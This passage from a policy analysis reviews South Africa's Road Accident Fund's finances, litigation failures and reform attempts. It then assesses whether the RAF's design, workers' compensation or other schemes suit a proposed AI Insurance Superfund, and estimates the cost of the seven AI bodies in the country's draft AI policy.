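BusinessTech's *How an important state-owned entity made R300 billion ‘disappear’* (2025) reported that the Auditor-General had tied the fund's poor audit results directly to the change. The fund took the Auditor-General to court and lost, because the country's Accounting Standards Board had not approved the new method. The Supreme Court of Appeal turned the fund down twice, in September 2024 and March 2025. A new board dropped the case before it reached the Constitutional Court, by which time the two sides had spent over R20 million on it, according to Parliament.

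By August 2026 the fund had gone back to the approved standard and received an unqualified audit opinion, its first after three adverse opinions in a row. Auditors in South Africa normally use the term "clean audit" only for an unqualified opinion with no significant findings about performance or compliance, though Moonstone applied it to this result. The opinion means that readers can rely on the accounts, not that the fund can pay its debts. In October, MPs were still worried about its irregular spending.

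### Why the legal bills grew

Until 2020, a panel of private law firms defended the fund in court. The fund cancelled the panel to save money and planned to use state attorneys and its own staff instead. It did not have enough of either, and thousands of cases went undefended.

When the fund does not defend a claim, the court can give a default judgment after hearing only the victim's evidence. Nobody challenges her estimate of lost income or asks whether she was partly to blame. The fund lost R15.7 billion in default judgments over four years, according to Moonstone's *SCOPA blames RAF’s litigation failures for billions in legal costs*, which describes a draft report by Parliament's Standing Committee on Public Accounts (SCOPA).

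The average cost of settling a claim roughly tripled from R114,008 in 2018/19 to R348,100 in 2024/25, far faster than inflation. SCOPA blamed much of the increase on the backlog and default judgments. The 20 highest-paid law firms representing claimants received R8.63 billion from the fund between April 2020 and December 2025. Just over half was for lawyers' fees, and the rest went on expert witnesses, interest, sheriffs and other expenses.

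The fund's former chief executive, Collins Letsoalo, repeatedly accused claimants' lawyers of fraud and of inflating claims. SCOPA did not rule out misconduct in particular cases, but it concluded that most of the legal costs came from the fund's failure to investigate and settle claims on time. SCOPA's explanation is more convincing, because a dishonest lawyer can exaggerate a claim much more easily when nobody turns up to oppose it.

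The problem continued in 2026. From April to June, the courts gave 1,775 default judgments against the fund, 29% of the cases on their rolls. The fund said it had defended 98.9% of summonses, but filing a notice of defence achieves little if nobody follows it up. The fund has about 130 state attorneys with roughly 6,000 cases each. If they worked eight hours a day for 220 days a year, each case would get less than 20 minutes a year. The fund wants to cut this to 600 cases each, which would take ten times as many lawyers unless the number of cases falls.

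Mediation may help more. The fund completed 252 mediations in the same quarter and settled 191 of them at least in part. It is also recruiting a separate team to work through old claims in Pretoria.

The claim form became another problem in 2022, when the fund began to demand more documents before it would accept a claim. Parliament heard that victims could spend up to R100,000 to meet the new requirements. The fund also discouraged people from claiming directly, without a lawyer, and direct claims fell from over 35,000 a year to just over 2,000.

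The Supreme Court of Appeal (2026) ruled against the stricter form in April. Only the transport minister may decide what the form requires, and he had apparently approved the fund's version without consulting the public or considering it properly. The fund argued that returning to the old form would make its administration less efficient, but the court held that this could not justify unlawful barriers to compensation.

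The ruling gave rejected claimants another chance, and the fund expected them to resubmit almost 160,000 claims. If half of these succeeded at the average cost for 2024/25, they would cost about R28 billion, more than the entire payment queue. The stricter form may have made the fund appear to owe less, but the injured victims still had a right to claim.

### The inquiry and the changes of leadership

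On 24 June 2025, SCOPA decided to hold a full inquiry. The Parliament of South Africa (2025) said this followed months of failed attempts to get complete and truthful information from the fund. Three weeks later the transport minister, Barbara Creecy, dissolved the board. Bizcommunity reported that she criticised the board's infighting, its failure to fill senior posts, the accounting case and its "reckless" suspension of Letsoalo.

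Cabinet appointed an interim board under Kenneth Brown in August 2025. Four people then led the fund in less than five months. Letsoalo's contract expired on 6 August, the board suspended his acting successor, the next chief executive resigned in November, and Radikwena Phora took over on 1 December. The chief financial officer was also among the four executives the board suspended as a precaution, according to Daily Maverick's *Four RAF executives suspended amid probe into R500bn liabilities and spending abuse* (2025).

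The inquiry heard evidence from October 2025 to February 2026. Nare reported that Letsoalo defied a summons to appear. Witnesses described two media contracts worth R500 million each. The fund had spent nearly R650 million on them within two years and could not confirm that all the advertisements had run. Daily Maverick (2026) also found that executives had received performance bonuses while auditors were rejecting the accounts.

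By July 2026, SCOPA planned to recommend criminal charges and the recovery of money from those involved. Cokayne (2026) reported in *RAF inquiry* that concerns about incompetence "dwarfed" even serious fears of corruption. This fits the figures, since the default judgments came to almost 16 times the R1 billion value of the two media contracts.

Waseem Carrim had taken over as permanent chief executive by October, according to Moonstone. The government was still appointing a permanent board.

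### What the fund gives people

The fund still helps people who would otherwise get little or no compensation. Many South African drivers have no private insurance and little money, so suing them would recover almost nothing, and the victim of a hit-and-run has nobody to sue. The fund pays victims in both cases, and it pays the children of a breadwinner killed by a driver with no assets. Victims do not need to have bought fuel or paid a premium.

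The Citizen's *RAF pays the money* reported that the Road Accident Fund paid R17.3 billion to victims and service providers in six months of 2025. Staff costs were under 6% of the fund's spending in 2025/26. That figure makes the fund look more efficient than it is, because its transfers probably include much of what it pays to claimants' lawyers, but most of the money still goes to settling claims.

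The levy is also cheap to collect. Private insurers would have to find millions of drivers, collect premiums from them and deal with those who did not pay. Brown calculated that the levy comes to about R70 a month for each person in South Africa, from which the fund has to cover lost income, medical care, funerals and general damages.

The fund's defenders can fairly argue that bad management caused much of the damage. The Act lets people claim directly from the fund and gives it 120 days to settle before they can sue, so SCOPA rejected the idea that costly litigation was inevitable. According to Parliament, the fund got a clean audit as recently as 2019/20.

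But good management alone would not have solved the fund's problems. Most of its liability of about R327 billion had built up before its worst years in court. Even an efficient fund would have to decide who caused each accident and estimate what each victim would have earned, while depending on a levy that covers only some road users. Better managers could reduce the cost of this work, but only Parliament could remove the need for it.

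### The attempts at a no-fault scheme

The government's *Road Accident Benefit Scheme Bill* (2017) would have replaced the fund with a scheme that paid fixed types of benefit to injured people, regardless of who caused the accident. Victims would still have had no right to sue the driver and would have lost all compensation for pain, suffering and disfigurement.

Such a scheme would not have reduced Sipho's benefits for speeding, and he would not have had to wait for anyone to decide who was to blame. But he would have lost the R400,000 in general damages, which was more than half of his claim. A driver who hit a tree through his own carelessness would have received a benefit instead of nothing.

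Critics objected to the bill's limits on benefits, its exclusion of some groups and the loss of common-law rights. The lawyers who objected stood to lose much of their work, but that does not make their objections wrong. The Constitutional Court's 2010 decision weakens the argument that victims must keep a right to sue, but it supports the concern about low benefits, because the court struck down the medical tariff for being too low. Parliament rejected the bill in 2020.

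The government then tried to repair the existing fund through the *Road Accident Fund Amendment Bill, 2023* (2023), but abandoned that bill in June 2025 and returned to the no-fault plan. By August 2026, Hlengwa said the revived no-fault bill was nearly complete and needed only a cost-benefit analysis, which covers a possible restructuring of the levy, compulsory third-party insurance and the effect of electric cars. The government has not explained how it will answer the objections that defeated the first version.

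The cost of a no-fault scheme is hard to predict. It saves money on lawyers, investigations and general damages, but it also has to pay people who caused their own accidents. It will need more money than the current fund if it sets benefits too high, but if they are too low, seriously injured people will be unable to afford care and will have no one to sue for the difference.

For now, the fund must manage on roughly its current income. In October Creecy rejected its request for a levy of R3 a litre and ruled out more government money, according to allAfrica's *Road Accident Fund to Receive No Additional Govt Funding* (2026). The higher levy would have raised about R15 billion a year at recent fuel sales, not enough to clear the existing payment queue in the first year. Creecy wants legislation with a clear schedule of benefits, but a bill would still have to pass Cabinet and Parliament.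 Until then, claimants must still prove that a driver was at fault.

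## Whether the Road Accident Fund's design suits harm caused by AI

The RAF pays only when someone was at fault, but the DCDT intended the Superfund for people who cannot easily prove fault. A fund that copied the RAF's fault requirement would reject many of the people it was supposed to help, however well the government ran it.

### The fault test

The RAF takes over a liability that a driver or owner already has. Section 19 of the *Road Accident Fund Act, 1996* excuses it from paying if neither would have been liable.

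One part of this design, its cover for hit-and-run accidents, would work for AI. Under section 17, the victim still has to show negligence, but a pedestrian can prove that a car ran a red light without knowing who was driving it. An AI fund could apply the same rule to a patient like Thandi, whose lung tumour an AI tool missed. If tests showed that someone had been careless with the tool, the fund could pay her first and work out later whether the developer, the distributor or the radiology practice was to blame.

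Cases in which nobody can show carelessness are harder. A court judging a car crash has witnesses, damaged vehicles and well-established rules about how a careful driver behaves. There are no such rules for how many scans of scarred lungs a developer should include in its training data. If the tool misses fewer tumours than most radiologists, it may be unclear whether anyone was at fault.

The Superfund could have tried to establish who was at fault. It could have hired experts, demanded old versions of the software and run tests that Thandi could not afford. Sometimes this would have settled the matter, but in the remaining cases the fund would have been guessing. The draft also offers a safety net only where liability is "difficult to determine". Read literally, that would have forced the fund to reject Thandi's claim as soon as its own experts established that the developer was liable.

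The alternative is to compensate anyone harmed by an AI system, regardless of fault. This rule is workable, and according to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026), a substantial body of scholarship supports it for opaque technologies. But the RAF requires fault, and Parliament rejected a no-fault road accident scheme in 2020. A no-fault fund for AI harm would cover people whom a fault test excludes, so it would need a different budget and different limits on claims from the RAF's.

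Choosing the right model at the start would be best, because switching later is expensive. Moonstone's *RABS revival enters final stretch as criticism over RAF reforms grows* reports an estimate by Patrick Atkinson, a Democratic Alliance MP, that running the RAF alongside its no-fault replacement could cost R70 billion to R80 billion a year, far more than the fuel levy brings in. An AI fund would at least start with no old claims.

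Self-driving cars would cause problems even for the RAF. Section 20 of its Act treats the person in control of a vehicle as the driver. Suppose a taxi with nobody at the wheel hits a pedestrian because its software misclassified her as a shadow. If the owner had maintained the car properly and installed every update, the pedestrian might be unable to prove negligence by anyone whose liability the RAF covers. The Act would not stop her from suing the developer, but she would then have the same difficulties as Thandi.

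The comparison with the RAF may have come from legal scholars. In *Liability for harm caused by AI in healthcare*, Bottomley and Thaldar suggested that a scheme for AI harm could draw on how the RAF compensates people. They combined this with the kind of reconciliation body that Thaldar and Pillay later recommended, modelled partly on the CCMA, which handles South African labour disputes. If the DCDT took the idea from them, it kept the fund and dropped the procedure that would have made arguments about fault less important.

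### What could replace the fuel levy?

Fuel use is a reasonable measure of how much risk a driver creates. Someone who drives 20,000 kilometres a year burns about twice as much fuel as someone who drives 10,000 in the same car, pays twice the levy and has roughly twice as many chances to hit somebody. The state also collects the levy from a small number of refiners and importers. However, fuel use is becoming a less accurate measure of risk. Daily Maverick (2026) reported that the transport department expects electric, hybrid and gas-powered vehicles to reduce the levy's revenue.

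AI has no unit of use that tracks risk the way a litre of fuel roughly does for driving. Counting decisions doesn't work, because a spam filter may make a million a day and hurt nobody, while a dosing tool that a hospital uses 20 times a day could kill a patient. Measuring computing power doesn't work either, because generating a short film takes far more of it than calculating a dose.

The state could instead charge for something that only loosely follows risk. The amounts below show what it would take to raise R300 million a year and are not estimates of the South African market:

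| Charge on | Example that raises R300 million | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Turnover from AI | 1% of R30 billion in sales | Companies would argue about how much of a product's price is for its AI |
| Licences | R100,000 a year for each of 3,000 licensed systems | Parliament would first have to create a licensing system |
| Cloud spending | 2% of R15 billion | It would tax ordinary websites and miss AI that runs on a company's own computers |
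| Certified systems | R300,000 a year for each of 1,000 systems | Companies could avoid it by not getting a certificate, unless certification was compulsory |

A charge on cloud spending would be the easiest to collect but would match risk least well. A turnover levy would take account of what a company can afford, especially if Parliament exempted small businesses, but a large maker of harmless video games would pay more than a small developer of surgical robots. A fee on certified systems would match risk most closely, because only high-risk systems would need a certificate and the fee could depend on the use. The fee should also depend on scale, so that a tool that reads 200 X-rays a year is charged less than one that reads 200,000.

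A levy quite close to the fuel levy is possible within a single industry. Radiology practices already count their scans, so a fund for medical AI could charge a few rand for each scan that an AI tool reads. Banks could pay for each automated credit decision. Setting the rates would be difficult, because somebody would have to decide how many credit decisions are as risky as one scan, and there are no claims records to base this on.

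Foreign suppliers complicate all of these options. South Africa has required foreign companies that sell electronic services there to register for VAT since 2014, and the revenue service could use the same register for a levy. But since April 2025 the register has excluded companies that sell only to VAT-registered businesses, which probably include many that sell AI to banks and private hospitals. Other developers give their models away, so they have no sales to tax.

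It would therefore be simpler to charge the organisation in South Africa that uses a high-risk system. A hospital would pay the same fee whether its tool came from Cape Town or California or was a free download, and it could ask a commercial supplier to lower the price to offset the fee. The government would need a reliable register of high-risk systems, which does not exist. It would also need an Act of Parliament, and only the finance minister may introduce a bill that imposes a national levy.

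### A hypothetical year

The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies published no estimate of the Superfund's income or claims. The hypothetical year below shows how a fund could run out of money even if its managers made no mistakes.

Suppose a levy brings in R300 million in a year. During that year, AI systems seriously injure 300 people, whose claims average R500,000. Several lenders also overcharge a total of 50,000 borrowers R4,000 each in interest because the credit model they all use misreads one piece of data.

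| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Levy income | R300 million |
| Administration (15%) | R45 million |
| **Left for claims** | **R255 million** |
| 300 injuries at R500,000 | R150 million |
| 50,000 borrowers at R4,000 | R200 million |
| **Total claims** | **R350 million** |
| **Shortfall** | **R95 million** |

Without the credit model, the fund would have finished the year with a surplus of R105 million. The model's one error cost each borrower a fairly small sum, but it cost the fund more in total than 300 serious injuries did.

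Road accidents are usually independent of one another. A driver who falls asleep in Durban does not make drivers in Polokwane fall asleep, so the number of accidents is fairly stable from year to year. Copies of the same AI model, however, make the same mistakes. Tran points out that a foundation model's errors can also spread to the many products other companies build on it, so a single fault might affect a clinic, a bank and an insurer in the same week.

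Losses that happen together are harder for a fund to cover than independent ones, even if the average loss is the same. Suppose each of 50,000 borrowers has a 2% chance of losing R4,000 in a given year. On average, 1,000 of them will lose a total of R4 million. If the errors are independent, the number who lose money will almost always be between 900 and 1,100, so a fund with R5 million can be confident of paying everyone. If all the borrowers instead depend on one model with a 2% chance of failing each year, the average annual loss is still R4 million, but the fund will owe nothing in 49 years out of 50 and R200 million in the other.

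Caps could close the gap in the hypothetical year, but claimants would bear the loss. A limit of R300,000 on each injury would save R60 million, which is not enough, and the most badly hurt people would lose that money. The fund could instead pay injuries in full and divide the remaining R105 million among the borrowers, who would get R2,100 each. Refusing all claims below R5,000 would leave the fund with a surplus, but the borrowers would get nothing.

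The last option is less harsh than it sounds, because a compensation fund is a poor way to handle the borrowers' claims. The administration budget comes to about R895 for each of the 50,300 claims, and processing tens of thousands of small claims would leave little for investigating injuries. The lenders already know whom they overcharged, so a regulator could order them to refund the money directly. The lenders could then claim against the company that supplied the model. The Superfund should cover only injuries and the few financial losses serious enough to ruin somebody.

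A fund that accepted mass claims would need reserves or reinsurance (insurance for insurers). One quiet year would produce a reserve of R105 million, enough to cover the bad year's R95 million shortfall if the quiet year came first. As a listed public entity, however, the fund would need the Treasury's consent to keep the surplus.

The RAF's Act lets it buy reinsurance (section 4), and the Superfund could do the same. For example, it could pay the first R75 million of the loss from any single faulty model and have a reinsurer pay the next R125 million, for a premium of R20 million a year. In the hypothetical year it would then spend R150 million on injuries, R75 million on borrowers and R20 million on the premium, leaving R10 million. A reinsurer would accept that price only if it expected such a loss less than about once every six years. To judge that, it would need to know how many lenders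 relied on the same model, and nobody keeps a record of this.

Tran describes a similar arrangement for nuclear power. Under the US Price-Anderson Act of 1957, private insurance covered the first $50 million to $65 million of damage from an accident, and the federal government guaranteed payment for damage above that. The guarantee encouraged companies to build reactors, but taxpayers took on the largest risks. An AI fund with a state guarantee would have the same effects, and Tran warns that the public could bear the losses while companies kept the profits.

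### Would developers still take care?

Drivers do not face lawsuits from the people they injure, but they still have good reasons to be careful, since they could die in a crash or go to prison for causing one. A developer in another country is in no physical danger when its AI system misses a tumour, so the threat of a lawsuit probably matters more to it.

For example, a developer that pays 2% of the total levy might be able to spend R5 million on extra tests and prevent 20 injuries, which would have cost R10 million at R500,000 each. If it had to pay for those injuries itself, the tests would save it R5 million overall. If the Superfund paid and every company's levy fell in proportion, the tests would cut the developer's levy by only R200,000. It might still run them to protect its reputation or satisfy a regulator, but the fund would have removed most of its financial reason to do so.

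Bottomley and Thaldar mention this objection to pooled funds and a related one, that blameless companies pay for harm they did not cause. Both are good objections to a flat levy combined with a ban on lawsuits. The draft includes neither the levy nor the ban, but a close copy of the RAF would have both.

The fund could restore much of the incentive by recovering what it had paid from any negligent company, but it would need a wider right of recourse than the RAF has.

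Recourse would still require the fund to prove fault, but Thandi would already have her money. The fund would also have better evidence than any single patient, because it could compare hundreds of claims and notice that the same tool kept missing tumours in scarred lungs. If it still could not prove negligence, it would bear the cost. That is acceptable, because a developer that took every reasonable precaution has no careless practices to correct.

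The fund could also charge higher premiums for more dangerous systems without proving negligence. It would have to measure the danger, though, and a developer's claims record would be a bad measure at first. If 1,000 systems caused 300 injuries a year, the average would be 0.3 per system, so one claim might be bad luck. Until there were more data, the fund should base premiums on the type of use, the number of people affected and the results of independent tests. Large developers could move to premiums based on their own records sooner.

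Some scholars would keep the right to sue. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019) describes a proposal by the legal scholar Tracy Pearl for a US fund that would cover injuries and deaths in crashes of self-driving cars. A sales tax on the cars would pay for it. Victims could apply to the fund and would give up their right to sue only if they accepted its offer. Manufacturers that joined would have to share data and take part in a programme to improve their designs.

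This is better than the RAF's ban on lawsuits, because a victim who gets a poor offer can still go to court. The threat of a lawsuit also gives the fund a reason to make fair offers. However, the worst manufacturers could decline to join. South Africa could fix this by making the levy and data sharing compulsory, while still letting victims choose between the fund's offer and court.

### Workers' compensation

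South Africa already has two schemes that pay without proof of fault, and both are better models for an AI fund than the RAF. They differ from it in who pays and in what a victim has to show:

| Scheme | Who pays | What the victim must show | Whom she can sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road Accident Fund | Buyers of fuel | Injury through a driver's or owner's fault | Not the driver, the owner or the driver's employer |
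| Workers' compensation | Employers | An injury or disease from work | Anyone liable except her employer |
| COVID-19 vaccine scheme | The state and donors | A sufficiently serious injury from a covered vaccine | Nobody, if she uses the scheme |

Under the *Compensation for Occupational Injuries and Diseases Act, 1993*, workers can claim for an injury at work without proving that their employer did anything wrong. Employers pay for this through a charge on their wage bills, at rates that depend on how dangerous the industry is. Section 35 bars workers from suing their employer.

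Negligence still matters under the Act. If the employer was negligent, section 56 lets the worker apply for extra compensation, and the state can then raise the employer's contributions. The basic payment doesn't depend on proving negligence. Section 36 also lets the worker sue any outside company that was liable, and lets the state recover from that company what it has paid her.

If a robot crushes a factory worker's hand, she can already claim workers' compensation and sue the developer, so the Superfund would not need to cover her. Because the draft does not exclude such injuries, however, the two funds could have spent months arguing over which should pay.

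Section 66 offers a useful way to deal with causation. The Act lists diseases and the kinds of work that cause them. If a worker does the listed work and gets the matching disease, the law presumes that the work caused it unless someone proves otherwise. An AI fund could keep a similar list. For example, it could presume that a tool contributed to a late diagnosis if the tool had marked a scan as clear and missed the same tumour again in a repeat test. Experts would add to the list as they learned more about how AI systems fail.

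The Act also requires employers to report an accident within seven days, and the state can fine those that do not up to the full amount of the compensation. A similar duty on hospitals and banks would help an AI fund greatly, because many victims would not otherwise know that an AI system was involved.

However, workers' compensation has a clear boundary, because an employee knows she has a job and usually knows whether she was hurt at work. "Harm from AI" will become harder to define as companies build AI into ordinary software. A sensible Act also does not ensure competent administration. South Africa's Auditor-General has repeatedly been unable to give an opinion on the accounts of the fund that pays workers' compensation claims.

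### The vaccine injury scheme

In 2021 the government set up a no-fault scheme for people injured by COVID-19 vaccines because Johnson & Johnson and Pfizer would not supply doses without one, according to Medical Brief.

The University of Oxford's *South Africa Covid Vaccine NFCS* describes a no-fault compensation scheme in which a patient's reaction must be reported within 30 days of its onset. A committee of independent experts then uses a World Health Organization method to decide whether the vaccine caused the injury. If the committee finds that it did, the patient has 30 days from hearing the result to file a claim, and a separate panel decides how much to pay.

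The amounts are fixed. If someone dies, the dependants share R150,000. A permanently disabled person gets R150,000 multiplied by a factor that rises with severity from 0.13 to 1.75, so the maximum is R262,500. People with permanent impairments below 5% get nothing. Those with temporary impairments above 25% get R5,000 a month for up to six months.

Fixed amounts would make an AI fund's costs much more predictable. In the hypothetical year, the 300 injuries would cost at most R78.8 million at these rates, instead of R150 million, and the shortfall would shrink to about R24 million. But the maximum of R262,500 per injury would not pay for a lifetime of care, and people who use the vaccine scheme cannot also sue.

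The scheme's early results show that compensation can still be difficult when nobody has to prove fault. The Mail & Guardian reported that, out of more than 32 million people vaccinated, 5,566 had lodged complaints about side effects, and that the scheme had paid nobody. A spokesperson for the medicines regulator said there was no direct link between the vaccine and any of the injuries. That may well have been correct, since among 32 million people some will fall ill soon after vaccination by coincidence. An AI fund would have the same difficulty establishing cause when a patient would have died even after a correct diagnosis.

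The vaccine committee also had an easier job than an AI fund would have. It dealt with two vaccines, which doctors had studied in large trials and which did not change every few months. An AI fund might have to examine thousands of systems, including versions that no longer exist.

The state had good reason to fund the vaccine scheme with taxpayers' money, since it bought the vaccines and wanted nearly everyone to take them. A company that sells AI for profit has a much weaker claim on public money. Tran makes an exception for harm from systems that the government uses or promotes. If a public clinic replaces a radiologist with an AI tool, the health department should help pay for the resulting injuries.

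### From robot funds to product liability

In February 2017, a European Parliament resolution suggested a robot fund much like the Superfund. Manufacturers, programmers, owners and users who paid into it might get limited liability. A registration number would link each robot to its fund, so anyone dealing with the robot could check what cover it had.

Like the South African draft, the resolution left open whether there should be one fund or several, and whether contributors should pay once or regularly. But Parliament was only asking the European Commission to study the idea, and the EU never created the fund. By 2020 Parliament itself opposed using a publicly funded EU scheme to fill gaps in insurance.

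The EU then turned to liability rules. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault easier to prove, but in 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal. The EU did pass a revised Product Liability Directive in 2024. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that go on the market after that date.

The revised directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes manufacturers liable for defects even if they were not negligent. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. If a case is so technical that the victim would have excessive difficulty proving that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, the court can presume either one if she shows it is likely. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, she can usually claim against the importer or the manufacturer's representative.

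These rules would help Thandi more than an underfunded Superfund would. She would not have to explain how the model worked, and she would have a local company to sue. The rules would not help her if the tool was as safe as people could reasonably expect. Under the directive, member states may also set up schemes for victims of defective products who have nobody to claim from, for example because the company is insolvent. These schemes should preferably not use public money. They are much narrower than the DCDT's proposal and easier to budget for.

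### What private insurers will cover

Companies can already buy some insurance against the harm their AI causes. *Acting with AI* (2026) notes that insurers are introducing AI-specific liability products and cites Munich Re and its subsidiary HSB. Ordinary policies may also pay. A radiologist's malpractice cover could apply if the radiologist relied carelessly on an AI tool, and a distributor's product liability cover could apply if the tool was defective.

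But liability insurance has the same limitation as the RAF. The insurer pays only when its customer is liable, so Thandi gets nothing if nobody is. The insurance mainly protects her if she wins a case and the company can't pay.

Insurers could encourage safer products by charging less for systems that pass good tests. *Acting with AI* warns that insurance alone may have the opposite effect, because an insured company has less to lose. It argues that liability should depend on the company's safeguards, including whether it had verified that its system stayed within set limits.

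Private insurance also works best for losses that are limited and fairly easy to predict. It suits errors like a chatbot giving one customer a wrong price, but not the failure of a foundation model in thousands of companies at once. Some American insurers have been trying to avoid such large-scale failures, and since January 2026 standard US policy wording has included optional exclusions for generative AI. If South Africa made insurance compulsory before insurers were willing to sell it, small developers might have to leave the market.

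Moonstone's *Actuarial study finds no single model resolves RAF challenges* describes a study in which three actuaries compared the current RAF, the proposed no-fault scheme and compulsory private insurance. They found that none of the three was at once reasonable, affordable, equitable and sustainable. One of the actuaries, George Schwalb, suggested a mixture in which everyone would get basic medical care and rehabilitation without proving fault, and liability insurance would pay further damages to victims who could prove it.

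This would suit AI better than the RAF's present design. A fund could pay limited benefits for serious injuries that an AI system had probably caused, and victims could sue for the rest. Lenders would refund overcharged borrowers themselves. In the hypothetical year, with benefits capped at R300,000, the 300 injuries would cost R90 million, and a levy of about R106 million would cover them and the administration. That cap would still be far too low for someone who needed lifelong care and could not prove that anyone was liable. Parliament would have to set a higher limit for such cases, and the levy would have to rise to pay for it.

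## Cost, staffing and the case for fewer new bodies

The seven bodies would have competed with one another, and with existing regulators, for money and AI specialists. The DCDT published no estimate of their cost. On the assumptions below, running all seven might have cost between R180 million and R720 million a year, excluding claims paid by the Superfund. The government could probably have funded the lower amount, but recruiting the specialists would have been harder.

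### What the draft says about money

The spending list in section 4.4 of the draft does not name the new bodies. The closest items are "regulatory systems" and "real-time analytics platforms", both vague terms. In section 10, the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies required every sector to set targets with a linked budget. The seven bodies belong to no sector, so this rule would not have required anyone to budget for them.

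The three-year plan put the design of the institutions and the search for funding in the same year, 2026/27. The DCDT would have struggled to do both at once, because the Treasury can't judge a request to fund a new regulator until it knows roughly how many AI systems the regulator would check.

In section 9.4.1.1, the department recommended regulation by "guardrails" because of the "prevailing resource-constrained and uncertain environment". The same reasoning would have supported proposing fewer institutions.

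### A rough estimate

The Information Regulator is the best South African guide to what a small new regulator costs. Its 2024/25 budget, which includes offices, computers and court cases, works out at about R1.2 million for each of its 92 employees. Based on Michalsons' figures for the following year, the cost was between R1 million and R1.4 million per employee, depending on how many of its 40 planned recruits the regulator hired.

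The estimate below uses R1.2 million per employee. The draft contains no staff numbers, so the ones used here are assumptions. The small version has roughly the minimum staff each body would need to start operating, and the large version has enough for most of them to do their jobs across the country.

| Body | Staff, small version | Staff, large version |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Commission | 15 | 50 |
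| AI Ethics Board | 10 | 20 |
| AI Regulatory Authority | 50 | 200 |
| AI Ombudsperson Office | 20 | 80 |
| AI Insurance Superfund | 20 | 100 |
| National AI Safety Institute | 15 | 50 |
| Integrated AI-Powered Monitoring Centre | 20 | 100 |
| **Total staff** | **150** | **600** |
| **Cost per year** | **R180 million** | **R720 million** |

The small version would cost about 1.3 times the Information Regulator's probable budget for 2026/27, and the large version about five times as much.

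Both figures are probably too low. They exclude the monitoring centre's computers, as well as the Superfund's claims, which came to R350 million in the hypothetical year described earlier. They are also calculated as if an AI expert cost no more than the Information Regulator's average employee. Paying 50 specialists R600,000 a year above that average would add R30 million.

The Road Accident Fund (RAF), whose staff cost about 6% of what it pays out, provides a check on the Superfund's figure. At that ratio, the Superfund could have afforded 17 or 18 employees on R350 million of claims, and they could hardly have investigated several hundred claims about complicated software. A small fund would therefore have spent a larger share of its income on staff than the RAF does.

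The biggest uncertainty is how much work the Regulatory Authority would have had. If South Africa had 3,000 high-risk systems and the authority checked each one every three years, it would have to check 1,000 a year. Two assessors who need four weeks for each system and work 44 weeks a year can check 11, so the authority would need about 180 assessors. Even the large version of the authority would then have had only 20 people left for everything else. The small version, with perhaps 30 assessors, would have taken 18 years to check every system once.

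If developers had assessed their own systems and the authority had checked one in ten of those assessments, about 20 assessors would have been enough. Who assessed the systems would have affected the budget far more than whether there were five bodies or seven.

R180 million is less than 1% of the R26.32 billion that vulekamali shows for the justice department in 2026/27, so the state could have afforded it. But the same money would have more than doubled the budget of the Information Regulator, which already has legal powers and more complaints than it can easily handle.

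### The argument for fewer bodies

The day before the gazette appeared, TechCabal's news article *South Africa chose flexibility over control in its new AI policy* (2026) praised the policy's restraint and described a plan that spread responsibility across existing agencies. The article refers to a version dated October 2024, but the gazetted draft is dated March 2026, so TechCabal may have read an older text. If so, the DCDT may have added some of the new bodies later.

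Duncan McLeod read the gazetted version and came to the opposite view. In a TechCentral article on 10 April, headlined "South Africa's draft AI policy is a bureaucrat's dream", he described "bureaucratic ambition" as the draft's most striking feature. He rightly questioned whether a government that struggles to fund its existing institutions could pay for seven more, and noted that none of the seven had a budget figure. He did not suggest which bodies to drop.

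The law firm DLA Piper called a framework made up of the Commission, the Ethics Board, the Regulatory Authority and the Ombudsperson sensible in principle. It objected mainly to the missing detail on how they would monitor and enforce compliance on a large scale. It also wanted the government to use existing law where possible and avoid "unnecessary or duplicate sources of regulation", and gave the data protection system built around POPIA as an example of what to build on. It was more doubtful about the Superfund, which it presumed taxpayers would have to fund, and asked on what basis they should do so when public finances were already strained.

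Michalsons' *South African AI policy guidance and overview* summarises critics' fears of fragmented rules, further strain on scarce AI skills, and barriers for start-ups. The law firm called these concerns valid but did not share the critics' conclusion.

The strongest argument for fewer new bodies concerns skills. At least five of the seven would have needed people who can test or build AI systems: the Regulatory Authority, the Ombudsperson, the Superfund, the Safety Institute and the monitoring centre. Section 4.7 also calls on ICASA to improve its AI capabilities and carry out algorithmic audits, and section 9.3.1 proposes Chief AI Officers or Chief Digital Officers for government institutions. If 40 departments each appointed one, they could hire as many experts as the Regulatory Authority and the Safety Institute would have needed to open.

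Malinga (2025), in *InfoReg accelerates digital projects despite budget constraints*, reported that the Information Regulator was already planning to expand its staff despite a tight budget. According to Michalsons' figures, its budget was to rise by 23% and its staff by 40%. The regulator would easily lose a good data scientist to a new authority that paid more, and that move would not make the country any better at regulating AI.

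The concern about small firms is reasonable but easy to exaggerate, because most AI companies would rarely have dealt with the Commission, the Safety Institute or the monitoring centre, and would have dealt with the Ombudsperson only after a complaint. The burden would have come mainly from the Regulatory Authority, the Ethics Board, industry regulators such as ICASA, and perhaps a levy for the Superfund.

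Suppose a start-up with six employees has to prepare separate documents for the Authority, the Ethics Board and ICASA, and each set takes 15 working days. The total is 45 days, or about 3% of the company's working time in a year. If the regulators accepted a single file that took 20 days, the burden would fall by more than half, even with all three bodies in place. The DCDT promised in section 9.2.2.1 to apply rules flexibly to start-ups, but a common set of documents would help them more than that general promise.

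Fewer bodies would still have to do the work. If the government dropped the Regulatory Authority and asked the Information Regulator to audit credit models, the government would still have to pay for the auditors. Most of the savings would come from doing fewer checks or choosing cheaper ones.

### The argument for dedicated bodies

The DCDT made its case for new institutions in section 2.2 of the draft. It argued that regulators often struggle to keep up with AI, and that South Africa lacks institutions equipped for risks such as algorithmic bias and unclear responsibility for automated decisions. This is particularly true of bias. The Information Regulator can examine how a bank collects and uses personal data, but testing whether a model underrates reliable borrowers in a township requires different skills.

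Michalsons argued that South Africa needs governance structures to make someone accountable for carrying out the policy. The experience of the earlier presidential commission supports this, since no permanent body was responsible for its recommendations and the national data centre was never built. But the argument only justifies making one body responsible for progress, because seven bodies could each blame the others.

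There is also a good case for a single place to complain. Naledi, the borrower refused a loan by a bank's model, can already complain to at least five places, and few people would know which to choose. The DCDT proposed the Ombudsperson to help people challenge decisions, but it never made this argument explicitly. A single office would be worth having even if it only sent each complaint to the right place and followed it up.

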